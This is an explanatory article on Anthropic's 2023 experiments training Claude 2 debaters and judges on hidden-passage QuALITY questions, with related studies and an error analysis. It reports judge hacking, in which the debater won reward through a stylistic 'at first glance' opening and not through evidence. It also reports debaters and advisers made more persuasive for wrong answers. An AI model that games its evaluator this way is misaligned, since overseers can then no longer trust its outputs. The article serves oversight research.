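# Anthropic's 2023 debate experiments: training Claude debaters on QuALITY

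## The idea of debate and the plan behind the experiments

Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted the research report "Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update" in November 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. It describes experiments in which copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 2 argued for opposing answers to reading-comprehension questions, and another model, which could not see the text, chose between the answers. Over 50 steps of training, the choosing model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A comparison model that saw the questions but no arguments stayed at about 67%.

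The experiments belong to research on scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) points out that this depends on the raters' ability to judge whether an output is correct or valuable. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of an AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science cannot score it well, and a careless score may reward a report that only sounds right.

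### The 2018 proposal

Debate is one proposed way around this. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, and the two debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself (self-play). After training, a user needs only the opening answer, because the model was trained to give answers it would have to defend in a debate.

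The scheme depends on the assumption that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies will keep meeting an opponent who can expose the lie, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated the assumption as an empirical question that has to be tested in each setting.

The running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument through the points they most dispute, rather than listing every consideration for and against each place. A debater who drops that line to start another ("Wait, no, Hawaii!") loses. The full case for an answer is a huge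 tree of points and counterpoints. If two strong opponents chose one path through the tree, that path is evidence about the rest, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a more exact version. In this version, the judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that it is fast. Working alone, *H* can answer only questions in the class P. If one AI system supplies a supporting argument *x* for *H* to check, the pair can answer a question *q* of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts", which is the class NP. If an opponent can reply with any *y*, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts", which is one level higher than NP. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the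 length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob identifies which one. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge can therefore check a count that no judge could make directly, using only addition, subtraction and one primality test. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and training does not guarantee optimal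 play.

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so the paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six non-black pixels. When the pixels were picked at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two debaters saw the whole image, and one claimed the true digit while the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, and a search procedure chose their moves. Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Much of the gain depended on making the dishonest debater name the false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater won 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

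These debaters saw more of the picture than the judge did, but they were not meaningfully better at reasoning. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" (a capability asymmetry) with "knows more" (an information asymmetry). Debate is meant for capability asymmetries, but information asymmetries are far easier to arrange in a laboratory, and the Anthropic experiments rely on one too.

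### The Anthropic–NYU agenda

By 2023 language models could write passable arguments. Sam Bowman, of New York University (NYU) and Anthropic, and Tamera Lanham, of Anthropic, drafted a research agenda that adapted the 2018 idea. Radhakrishnan's experiments were steps towards that agenda. The draft was about nine months old when the post appeared, and Radhakrishnan warned readers not to take it as a precise specification. The agenda has six defining features.

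| Feature | Anthropic–NYU agenda | 2018 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two players, two choices | Experimenters assign each debater one of two answers | Debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one |
| No imposed structure | Debaters and judge develop norms of argument during training | The judge follows set instructions, such as ruling against a debater who switches arguments |
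| Whole argument judged | The judge weighs the full transcript | The debate narrows to one line of argument, and one exposed flaw is enough to lose |
| Trained judge | The judge practises on questions with known answers | A person judges from instructions; a model may learn to predict that person's verdicts to save time |
| Self-play | Debaters train against each other while the judge is also learning | Debaters train against each other; the digit experiment kept the judge fixed |
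| Undecided debates | The judge may decline to favour either side | The judge names a winner, though a debater can win by showing that the question is too hard to settle |

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, no debater has to lie, and nobody earns a reward specifically for fooling the judge. Assigning the answers gives up this property, which they valued. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), an NYU study from the same line of research, assigned sides so that one debater was always right and the other always wrong, which let researchers measure whether the judge found the truth. Bowman (2023) gave a second reason in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from December of that year. When an audience member asked why AI systems should not work more like peer reviewers, who argue for what they believe,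 Bowman answered that a model may not choose the side that the evidence supports, which makes the situation closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect.

Training the judge is the more contentious change. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed and warned that training the judge and debaters together would be "particularly bad as a test of debate", because it uses knowledge of the truth that the method is supposed to do without. Bowman's plan is to train the judge in domains where people can check the answers, then rely on it in harder domains where they cannot. Bowman called it "a big open question" whether the skill carries over, and experiments on a single dataset cannot settle it.

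Letting debates end undecided is a response to the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 when they ran debates between people about counterintuitive physics problems. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small steps. Both debaters knew the argument was wrong, but neither could say with confidence where the mistake lay. A judge who had to pick a winner might reward such an argument, so the judge is allowed to stay at even odds. Bowman was content for many debates to end without a verdict as long as the verdicts that judges did reach were right. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up some of the original method's power. In the 2018 game, an opponent's failure to refute a claim could count as proof of it, but a judge who demands a complete positive case cannot accept that as proof.

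Bowman conceded two limits. The first is that the method fails if the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge. His example was an answer whose proof requires going through an exponential number of cases. Counting primes is a problem of this type, and the 2018 game handles it by narrowing the dispute to one number. Bowman agreed that the original proposal aims at such cases, but thought researchers still had to solve theoretical problems before anyone could put that version into practice.

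The second limit is that people may have blind spots, meaning topics or types of argument on which they keep making the same mistake however often a trainer corrects them. Another audience member argued that because one of the two debaters is always arguing for a wrong answer, training should produce debaters that hide their errors where judges cannot see them. Bowman granted that if such blind spots exist, "none of this works," but replied that the judges would be a small, heavily trained group whose job was to verify safety or to check other methods. Bowman's hunch was that a careful judge would probably learn to resist any fallacy after losing to it enough times, though Bowman said there was little good evidence either way.

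### QuALITY and the hidden passage

To test this, researchers need questions that an expert can answer reliably and a judge cannot. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had built a suitable dataset, *QuALITY*, at NYU to measure how well language models understand long documents. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts, most of them science-fiction stories from the free library Project Gutenberg. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and take tens of minutes to read.

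Professional writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four answer options, earning bonuses for difficult ones. Three or five people then answered the questions after reading the whole text without a time limit, and five others answered after having 45 seconds to skim it or search for keywords. Questions that most of the skimmers got wrong form a "hard" subset, about half of the total. When new readers with unlimited time answered a sample of questions, their majority answer matched the official one on 93.5% of the sample and on 89.1% of the hard questions.

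Hiding the passage from the judge turns QuALITY into a debate task. Only the debaters can read the story, so the judge has to rely on their arguments and the excerpts they quote. General knowledge helps only a little because the stories are mostly fiction. The best model that Pang and colleagues trained on the questions and answer options alone scored 43.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The wording evidently gives away some answers, so a fair test needs a blind judge for comparison, one that sees only the question and the answer choices. The dataset also limits how long a debate can usefully run. Bowman noted that if the debaters keep quoting for long enough, the judge ends up with the entire story and can ignore the arguments.

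### What happened when people debated

The first attempts on these questions failed. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could have at most 500 characters and up to three supporting snippets from the text. The judges were 194 online workers who chose between the two answers with 90 seconds of access to the passage. Some saw only the passage, some also saw the snippets, and some saw both the snippets and the arguments. Workers did best with the passage and snippets and worst with the passage alone, so the snippets helped and the arguments added nothing. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

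One explanation was that the writers had worked independently, so neither argument exposed the faults of the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding a round of counter-arguments. They also selected the 16 stronger judges from a pool of 32, gave them up to five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw snippets without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Stronger incentives to abstain reduced both right and wrong answers, but arguments still didn't help. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result, since reviewers rated the quality of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

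Michael and colleagues got a better result with a different protocol. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from NYU's competitive debate team, acted as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. The questions came from the hard subset, and the judge never saw the story. After simultaneous opening statements, the judge and the two debaters took turns writing up to 750 characters each. Debaters could use up to 250 of those characters for verified quotations. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer every round, and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

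For comparison, the researchers devised consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. They meant it to represent a worst case of training from human feedback, in which a person rates one persuasive system but cannot check what it says. They also ran both formats with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in place of the human debaters and advisers, but kept human judges.

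| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted text per round (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten points, and the debate transcripts were about a third shorter. The statistical evidence is moderate (p = 0.04), and the comparison was uneven because the consultancy sessions began only in June and the mix of participants changed over the months. The agenda also needs cautious judges who know when to leave a debate undecided, but these judges were overconfident. When they reported at least 95% confidence in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

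Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared with GPT-4, which Michael and colleagues attribute largely to the model lying poorly. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant was dishonest and 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant was, which was higher than the 74% they managed when GPT-4 argued for the truth. As a debater, GPT-4 quoted little, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared in the debate. The researchers concluded that as experts grow more skilled, debate improves and consultancy gets worse. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing one model with one group of people, and neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result.

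Michael and colleagues point to three differences that could explain why debate helped here and not in the two earlier studies. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater always had to expect a rebuttal. Their judge could question the debaters. The earlier judges could also skim the story themselves, which may have left them little reason to read the arguments closely. It is unclear how much rebuttal matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study on code, logic and mathematics, the more capable models did equally well with and without it.

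The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus snippets with snippets alone. Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one adviser and never tested a judge who saw only the quotations, so their 84% result is compatible with the earlier finding that most of the help judges get comes from the quoted text. Radhakrishnan's design hid the passage completely, as Michael and colleagues did, but each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the opponent's, as in the first of the two failed studies.

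## How the debaters and the judge were trained

The plan in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* was to run tests without any training, then train the debater with reinforcement learning against a fixed judge, and finally train the debater and judge together, with each step requiring more resources than the last. The aim was to find out whether models at Claude 2's level were good enough for debate research at all. Every model started from a fine-tuned version of Claude 2, so the debaters' main advantage over the judge was that they could read the passage.

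### From four answers to two

Radhakrishnan reduced the four answers to each QuALITY question to two, the correct one and a wrong one that the judge's instructions describe as the most plausible distractor. Radhakrishnan selected this distractor using the opinions of people who had read the whole text and the mistakes of people who had only skimmed it. Parrish and colleagues had used the same evidence in their first study, keeping a wrong answer if at least three of the five skimmers had picked it or if more than half of the full readers had named it the best distractor.

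A judge choosing at random is right 50% of the time with two answers, instead of 25% with four. The judge also learns less about the story with two answers, since four would bring four arguments, each with its own quotations. Radhakrishnan was unsure of the net effect, but guessed that four choices would lower the judge's accuracy and widen its lead over some of the baselines.

Radhakrishnan used 1,586 questions for training and held back another 500, drawn at random, for testing. The total of 2,086 matches the size of QuALITY's development set, one of the dataset's three parts. Radhakrishnan does not name the source in the update, but if these are the same questions, the test was a little easier than it looks. Only 1,065 of the development questions belong to the hard subset, although the judge was told that fewer than half of the skimmers got each question right. About a quarter concern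 magazine articles and other non-fiction, where general knowledge can help a judge. The development set also covers just 115 texts, with about 18 questions on each, so a random draw of questions would put nearly every text in both the training and test sets. The judge would then face test questions about stories on which it had already read arguments. Michael and colleagues avoided this by letting each participant judge only one question per story.

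### One statement each

In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and were not coherent enough to argue over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore simplified the task to a single opening statement, in which each debater made the best case for its answer and rebutted the most obvious objections without seeing the other side's statement. The published examples run to several paragraphs, far longer than the 500 characters that Parrish and colleagues had allowed.

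When debaters take turns, each one knows everything the other has argued so far. Simultaneous statements turn debate into a game of imperfect information, in which each debater has to prepare for arguments it cannot see. Radhakrishnan thought this format kept many of debate's benefits, but expected to return later to debates with several rounds, possibly with the judge taking part.

Under this format, a debater can refute only the lies it predicts. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, 25% of the judges' mistakes involved a judge ending the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. But in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models, even though the shorter debates gave them less to read.

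### Checking quotations

The judge could not read the story, so it needed a way to tell real quotations from invented ones. Radhakrishnan instructed the debaters to put every quotation between special tags. A program then searched the story for the quoted words and labelled the quotation as verified if it found them and unverified if it didn't. The match was fairly strict, so a harmless copying slip received the same label as a fabrication. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations.

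The debaters had no quotation limit, so Claude could have quoted the entire story, but the amount it quoted stayed roughly constant during training. Radhakrishnan would have penalised a sharp rise. Michael and colleagues did limit quotation in their human debates, where the judge saw 3.5% of the story on average.

The verified label means only that the quoted words appear in the story. One of the three debates that Radhakrishnan published concerns a Mrs. Perkins and a character named Johnny. The debater arguing for the correct answer twice quotes a line in which Johnny laughs and asks why she is going to Earth, presenting it as his reaction to two different events. Both quotes are labeled as verified, though the debater's description of at least one is probably wrong.

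### Trials without training

Reinforcement learning is slow and takes a lot of compute, so Radhakrishnan first imitated its effect with best-of-N sampling. The debater writes N arguments for its assigned answer, and the procedure keeps the one that gives the highest judge model confidence in that answer.

The judge needs something to weigh each argument against, so Radhakrishnan supplied a dummy opponent, a single sentence that asserted the other answer without evidence. Writing N arguments for each side and matching every argument against every opposing one would imitate self-play more closely. With N = 8, however, that takes 64 judgments per question, compared with 16 using the dummy. The dummy opponent worked well in practice.

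Versions of Claude 2 with different values of N then debated each other in a round-robin tournament, and their wins and losses gave each version an Elo rating, a measure of skill best known from chess. Before going on to reinforcement learning, Radhakrishnan wanted to see the following:

- The debater writes reasonable arguments for both right and wrong answers, as far as a wrong answer permits, and neither refuses to argue for the wrong one nor reasons in an obviously confused way.
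- The debater's Elo rating rises steadily as N increases.
- A judge that reads the arguments beats a blind judge, even one that may reason step by step before answering. The judge's own results should also improve with aids such as step-by-step reasoning or a majority vote over several attempts.

The judge did not have to perform as well as a model that could read the passage. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably impossible without training the judge. The results of the trials were roughly as hoped, though the update gives no figures.

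The Elo condition was easy to meet because the judge that decided who won had also selected the arguments, based on how convincing it found them. When a reader raised this, Radhakrishnan agreed that the condition was basically a sanity check. It also tested whether the dummy opponent was an acceptable shortcut and provided a baseline for comparing the gains from training.

### The debater's reward

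In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that score well. For each training question, one copy of the debater argued for answer A and another for answer B. The judge then read the question, the two answers and the two arguments. Its prompt stopped mid-sentence, just after an opening bracket, so that the next token should be the letter of an answer. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities.

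Each debater's reward is the judge's logit for the letter that debater is defending ("A" or "B") minus the logit for the other letter, so the two debaters' rewards always sum to zero.

For example, suppose that *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.2. The first debater receives +1 and the second receives −1. If the judge can answer only A or B, its probability for A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Both arguments came from the same model, so training makes that model more likely to produce arguments like the winning one and less likely to produce arguments like the losing one.

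This reward is the logarithm of the odds the judge gives the debater's answer, so it has no upper limit. Raising the judge's confidence from 50% to 73% earns a debater 1 point, and raising it from 95% to 99% earns about 1.65. Michael and colleagues instead scored their human debaters by the logarithm of the judge's probability, which makes the second increase worth only about a ninth as much as the first. Claude therefore had much more reason than the human debaters to keep trying to persuade a judge that was already nearly convinced. This incentive is useful if only better evidence can raise the judge's confidence further, but harmful if tricks can raise it too.

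At first, the reward for each argument also included a score from a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a response. In the invented example, preference scores of 0.5 and 0.3 would change the two rewards to +1.5 and −0.7. In further experiments, Radhakrishnan found that the preference score was unnecessary, since the judge's logits alone gave qualitatively similar results.

The reward does not depend on which answer is correct, so a debater that wins with the wrong answer gets the same reward as one that wins equally convincingly with the right answer.

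### Training the judge in parallel

In the fullest version of the experiment, the judge was also trained, using a random share of the training questions. It learned to predict the letter of the correct answer from the question, the possible answers and the two arguments. This is supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers. A separate blind judge was trained on the same questions without the arguments.

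| Model | What it reads | What its training rewards | Uses correct answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debater | Question, answers and full passage | Raising the judge's logit for the assigned answer above the other | No |
| Judge | Question, answers and both arguments | Predicting the correct letter | Yes |
| Blind judge | Question and answers | Predicting the correct letter | Yes |

Training the blind judge as well keeps the comparison fair. With practice, a judge could improve by picking up hints in the wording of the questions, without getting better at weighing arguments. A blind judge with the same practice would pick up those hints too, so the important figure is how far the judge outperforms the blind one. Michael and colleagues warned that an AI judge might answer from what it learned about the Project Gutenberg stories in its original training. A blind judge would reveal only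 some of that knowledge, because long quotations could lead a model to recall a story that a short question does not identify.

Keeping the correct answers away from the debater fits Bowman's plan to rely on trained judges in domains where nobody has an answer key. The debater can still train in those domains because its reward comes only from the judge. Radhakrishnan proposed testing this later by freezing the trained judge and continuing to train the debater against it on a new task.

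Parallel training also solved a problem that had appeared while the judge was fixed. The debater had learned stylistic cues that swayed the judge. When arguing for a wrong answer, it always opened by saying that "at first glance" the other answer might appear correct, but a closer look at the passage favoured the answer it was defending. This opening, which contains no evidence about the story, is an example of judge hacking, in which a debater wins reward by exploiting the judge's biases instead of arguing better.

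Radhakrishnan reported that the problem went away once the judge trained alongside the debater. This is probably because a judge trained on correct answers learns to vote against a phrase that appears mainly in arguments for wrong ones. If both sides used the phrase equally, the judge would learn to ignore it. This account comes from a reply to a reader and is not supported by figures. Radhakrishnan also warned that researchers would have to keep watching for such exploits, and judge hacking did appear again in debate experiments published in July 2026.

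The reader had asked about a more extreme version, in which debaters gradually start writing text that persuades a judge model but makes no sense to people. Radhakrishnan had seen nothing like it, but did not rule out that it could happen with further training.

### An example debate

The three published debates come from the strongest debater, which combined 50 steps of training with best-of-16 sampling. One debate is about Keith Laumer's science-fiction story *The Star-Sent Knaves*. The question is where one character, Dan, brought another, Blote, in a flying machine called the carrier. Answer A is a time machine factory, and answer B, the correct one, is a prison.

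The argument for the factory contains three verified quotations. Dan finds a company named Time, Incorporated in a directory and tells Blote that it makes and sells time machines. He then points out a building, and Blote steers towards its roof, where he says that "this must be the assembly area." The argument ends with the claim that nothing in the passage indicates a prison.

The debater arguing for the prison relies on a quotation in which Dan stares through the haze and says, "This is where they do time," before the machine passes through a barred door. The program marked this quotation as unverified. Radhakrishnan does not explain why, but a small copying error would have been enough. The debater also responds to the other side in advance, as the format requires, by arguing that Dan was only pretending to know of a factory. The debater's only verified quotation describes the flight to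 the building, which fits either answer.

A judge that strictly followed its instructions would have had to disregard the best evidence for the correct answer. A careful judge might still have found a clue in the argument for the factory, which quotes Blote's remark that the machines have "a bar-type construction," since that sounds a lot like a row of prison cells. The debater arguing for the prison never saw its opponent use this line, so it could not point out the bars, and it had no second turn to correct its own quotation. Radhakrishnan published the judge's prompt and the correct answer but not the judge's verdict, so it is unknown whether the judge chose correctly.

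### Why the judge had to choose

The judge had to pick an answer in every debate in these experiments, although the Anthropic–NYU agenda allows debates to end undecided. Radhakrishnan told a reader that the requirement was mainly for simplicity and that later work would probably let the judge abstain.

Abstention is meant to make dishonesty harder to reward. Ideally, a dishonest debater would win only if its own case was sufficient and the honest debater had neither made a sufficient case nor rebutted the dishonest one. Honest debaters would also find it harder to win, but Radhakrishnan accepted this because debate already rests on the assumption that the honest side has a built-in advantage.

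However, Radhakrishnan saw debate mainly as a method for low-stakes alignment, where a system's average performance matters more than any single mistake. An occasional wrong verdict does limited damage in such cases, so the option to abstain matters less. Even without that option, the reward could still reflect the judge's uncertainty. If the judge found the two arguments equally convincing, it would give the two letters nearly equal logits, and neither debater would gain or lose much.

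## What the experiments measured and found

Radhakrishnan measured how often each debater won and how often the judge chose the correct answer on the 500 held-out questions. Debaters were rewarded only for winning, so debate can work as a way of supervising AI only if better debaters also lead the judge to better answers. Both rates rose, but the judge was learning at the same time as the debaters, and most of the evidence suggests that its own training produced the rise in accuracy.

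### Debater skill

Debaters from later in training beat earlier ones, and best-of-N sampling made them stronger still. The two gains stacked, according to the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Bowman put the improvement at about 100 Elo points. If a debater's rating is *d* points above its opponent's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

which comes to 64% for a lead of 100 points. The improved debater should therefore win about 64 of every 100 debates against the original, provided that each argues for the correct answer equally often.

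As in the earlier trials, the best-of-N gains are mainly a sanity check, because the same judge selected and scored the arguments. The gains from reinforcement learning have a similar weakness, since a debater can raise its rating by learning one judge's preferences, as it did with the "at first glance" opening.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a tougher test on hidden-passage QuALITY, using judges that had no part in selecting the arguments. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive arguments, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates. These judges were still more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

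To check quality, Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the debater had written them. The debaters seemed to be learning to find the best line of argument and evidence for each answer, and Bowman had the same impression from the transcripts. This is some reassurance that the debaters were not winning through tricks alone, but neither researcher reported scores.

### Judge accuracy

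For each version of the judge, Radhakrishnan pooled the results of all the debaters, regardless of how much training they had or the value of N. Both sides in each debate were the same version of the debater, so neither had an advantage in skill.

| Training steps | Judge accuracy | Blind judge accuracy | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
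| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

The judge's error rate fell from 26.9% to 22.3%, or 23 fewer mistakes in 500 questions. The blind judge did not improve with practice. Radhakrishnan's explanation is that it could only memorise the training answers, which don't help with new questions. The judge therefore probably improved by evaluating the arguments better rather than by picking up hints in the wording.

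This comparison is weaker if the training and test questions shared stories, as seems likely, because only the judge that read arguments could have learned facts about those stories.

The blind judge's 67% is also surprisingly high for a choice between two answers. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the same task, with only the question and two answers, and it scored 48%, no better than guessing. They used 47 questions from the hard subset, keeping only those that everyone who read the full text had answered correctly. GPT-4-Turbo was a stronger model than Claude 2, so the difference probably comes from the questions. Radhakrishnan's seem to have been easier to guess, which left less room for the arguments to improve the judge's accuracy.

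### How much of this could be chance

The update gives no margins of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate them. If a model answers *n* independent questions and gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 500 questions and the accuracies in the table, this is about 2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the accuracy, which gives about 69% to 77% for the untrained judge and 74% to 81% for the trained one.

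These intervals overlap. If the two results were independent, the 4.6-point rise would have a standard error of 2.7 and fall just short of conventional significance. But both versions of the judge answered the same questions, and in such cases Miller recommends comparing results question by question, which removes the noise from questions that are hard for both. If the two versions' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would drop to 1.9 and the rise would be significant. Radhakrishnan did not publish the correlation, but two versions of one model, 50 training steps apart, probably get many of the same questions wrong.

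The estimate of 2 points is only a guide, for several reasons:

- The figures pool several debaters on the same questions, so the judge answered each question more than once. Averaging repeated answers removes some noise, which makes the true error a little smaller. However, the repeats don't count as extra questions, and treating them that way would make the results look far too precise.
- Several questions may concern the same story, and a judge that misunderstands a story may get all of them wrong. Miller found that this tripled the standard error on a dataset with about 16 questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on one with three or four. If Radhakrishnan's questions came from QuALITY's development set, the test had about four per text, so the correction should be small.
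- The formula covers only the choice of questions. A second training run might have ended with a better or worse judge.

The trained judge's lead of 10.7 points over the blind judge is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase from 5.9 points is less certain because it combines the errors in four separate figures.

### Stronger debaters

Radhakrishnan also plotted judge accuracy against the debaters' Elo rating, still using two equally skilled debaters. If debate becomes more useful as AI systems improve, accuracy should rise with the debaters' skill, perhaps most for the trained judge. Radhakrishnan found no strong effect. The update describes this as disappointing but not clearly a bad sign for debate, because the models' limited ability at the time was the more likely cause.

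The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. An improvement of 100 Elo points is small, and each accuracy figure had an error of about 2 percentage points, so a rise of two or three percentage points would be hard to detect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a much larger improvement in skill, with the fully trained debater beating its starting version 82.5% of the time, but judge accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points.

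Radhakrishnan's debaters became more persuasive without obviously making the judge less accurate. That is a better result than Khan and colleagues found with a single adviser. When they made the adviser more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because the adviser improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

Differences in the debaters' skill, measured by Elo rating, "quite seriously impacted" the judge's accuracy, whereas an ideal judge would choose the correct answer no matter how skilfully each side argued. The judge from step 50 was notably less affected than earlier versions, though Radhakrishnan saw clear room for improvement.

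With equal debaters, the trained judge's 77.7% accuracy means that the honest side wins with odds of about 3.5 to 1. A lead of 100 Elo points multiplies a debater's odds by about 1.8. If these two effects simply combine, the trained judge would be right roughly 86% of the time when the honest debater is 100 points stronger, and roughly 66% of the time when the dishonest debater is. The 66% is slightly below the blind judge's score, so the trained judge would have done about as well without reading the debate. The untrained judge would be right about 60% of the time against the stronger dishonest debater, so reading the debate would have made it less accurate.

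Self-play is supposed to prevent such mismatches by giving both debaters the same general skill, but one copy of the model can still write a worse argument on a particular question. In the debate about Dan and Blote, for example, the honest debater's best quotation was labelled unverified.

### Which training made the difference

The results bear on whether training a judge on debates makes it more accurate, and whether training the debaters to win does so. The second question matters more for supervising advanced AI, because only the debaters can be trained without an answer key.

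The accuracy table supports only the first claim. Each row pools all the debaters, so the rows differ in how much training the judge had received. The final figure of 77.7% includes debates between untrained debaters. Testing the second claim requires keeping the judge fixed and comparing its accuracy on debates between weaker and stronger debaters. The plot of accuracy against Elo rating roughly makes this comparison and shows no strong effect.

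The debaters' training might still have helped indirectly, by giving the judge better arguments to learn from. Researchers could test this by training a second judge using only arguments from the untrained debater. There is some evidence that a judge can improve without debater training. GPT-3.5-Turbo became a more accurate judge after Khan and colleagues trained it on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected, using the correct answers as labels.

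This distinction explains why two accounts of Radhakrishnan's results seem to conflict. Bowman told an audience that even as the dishonest debater improves, "the overall system is better at producing true answers." *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* says that earlier work on training debaters, meaning Radhakrishnan's, "failed to show significant increases in evaluator accuracy."

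Bowman was describing the whole system, and the trained judge was more accurate even though some of the debaters it faced had become more persuasive. The later study examined the debaters' contribution. Its judge never trained on transcripts from the debaters it was evaluating, so the 4-point rise must have come from changes in the debaters. Both accounts can be correct, but Bowman also attributed the improvement to training the debaters and judge together, which the published figures don't establish.

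### Missing comparisons

Comparing the judge with a blind judge shows that the debates helped, but it doesn't show which part of them helped. Radhakrishnan reported no results for consultancy, quotations without arguments, a judge that could read the passage, or human judges. Khan and colleagues, whose team included Radhakrishnan and Bowman, later tested all four on the same task. Their debates were three rounds long and took place between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, so the results are only a rough guide to what Radhakrishnan would have found.

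A consultancy test, in which the judge hears from one adviser with access to the story, would have shown whether the judge needed two opposing debaters. A single adviser might also have raised accuracy above the blind judge's 67%. In Khan and colleagues' tests on 47 questions, model judges scored 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. Debate also scored higher when the team repeated the comparison on 400 questions.

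The most important omission is probably a judge that sees only the quotations. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately from quotations alone than from quotations and arguments together, because the arguments made the dishonest side more persuasive. Parrish and colleagues' studies had already suggested that people get most of their help from the excerpts. Radhakrishnan's judge may therefore have gained its whole lead over the blind judge from reading parts of the story. If so, the debaters would still have been useful for choosing what to quote, but the judge would have gained little from their arguments.

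Testing a judge with the full passage would have shown how much the scores could still improve. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story. If Claude 2 had matched that score on Radhakrishnan's questions, the debates would have closed about two-fifths of the gap between the blind judge and one with the full text. Bowman acknowledged in the talk that the absolute scores were "still not great."

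In his slides from the talk, Bowman describes model judges as probably a good proxy for humans during training. The 2024 results only partly support this. Human judges were more accurate than model judges with both methods, scoring 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 10 points for human judges and 22 for model judges. An experiment that uses only model judges could therefore exaggerate how much debate would help people.

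### Radhakrishnan's conclusions and next steps

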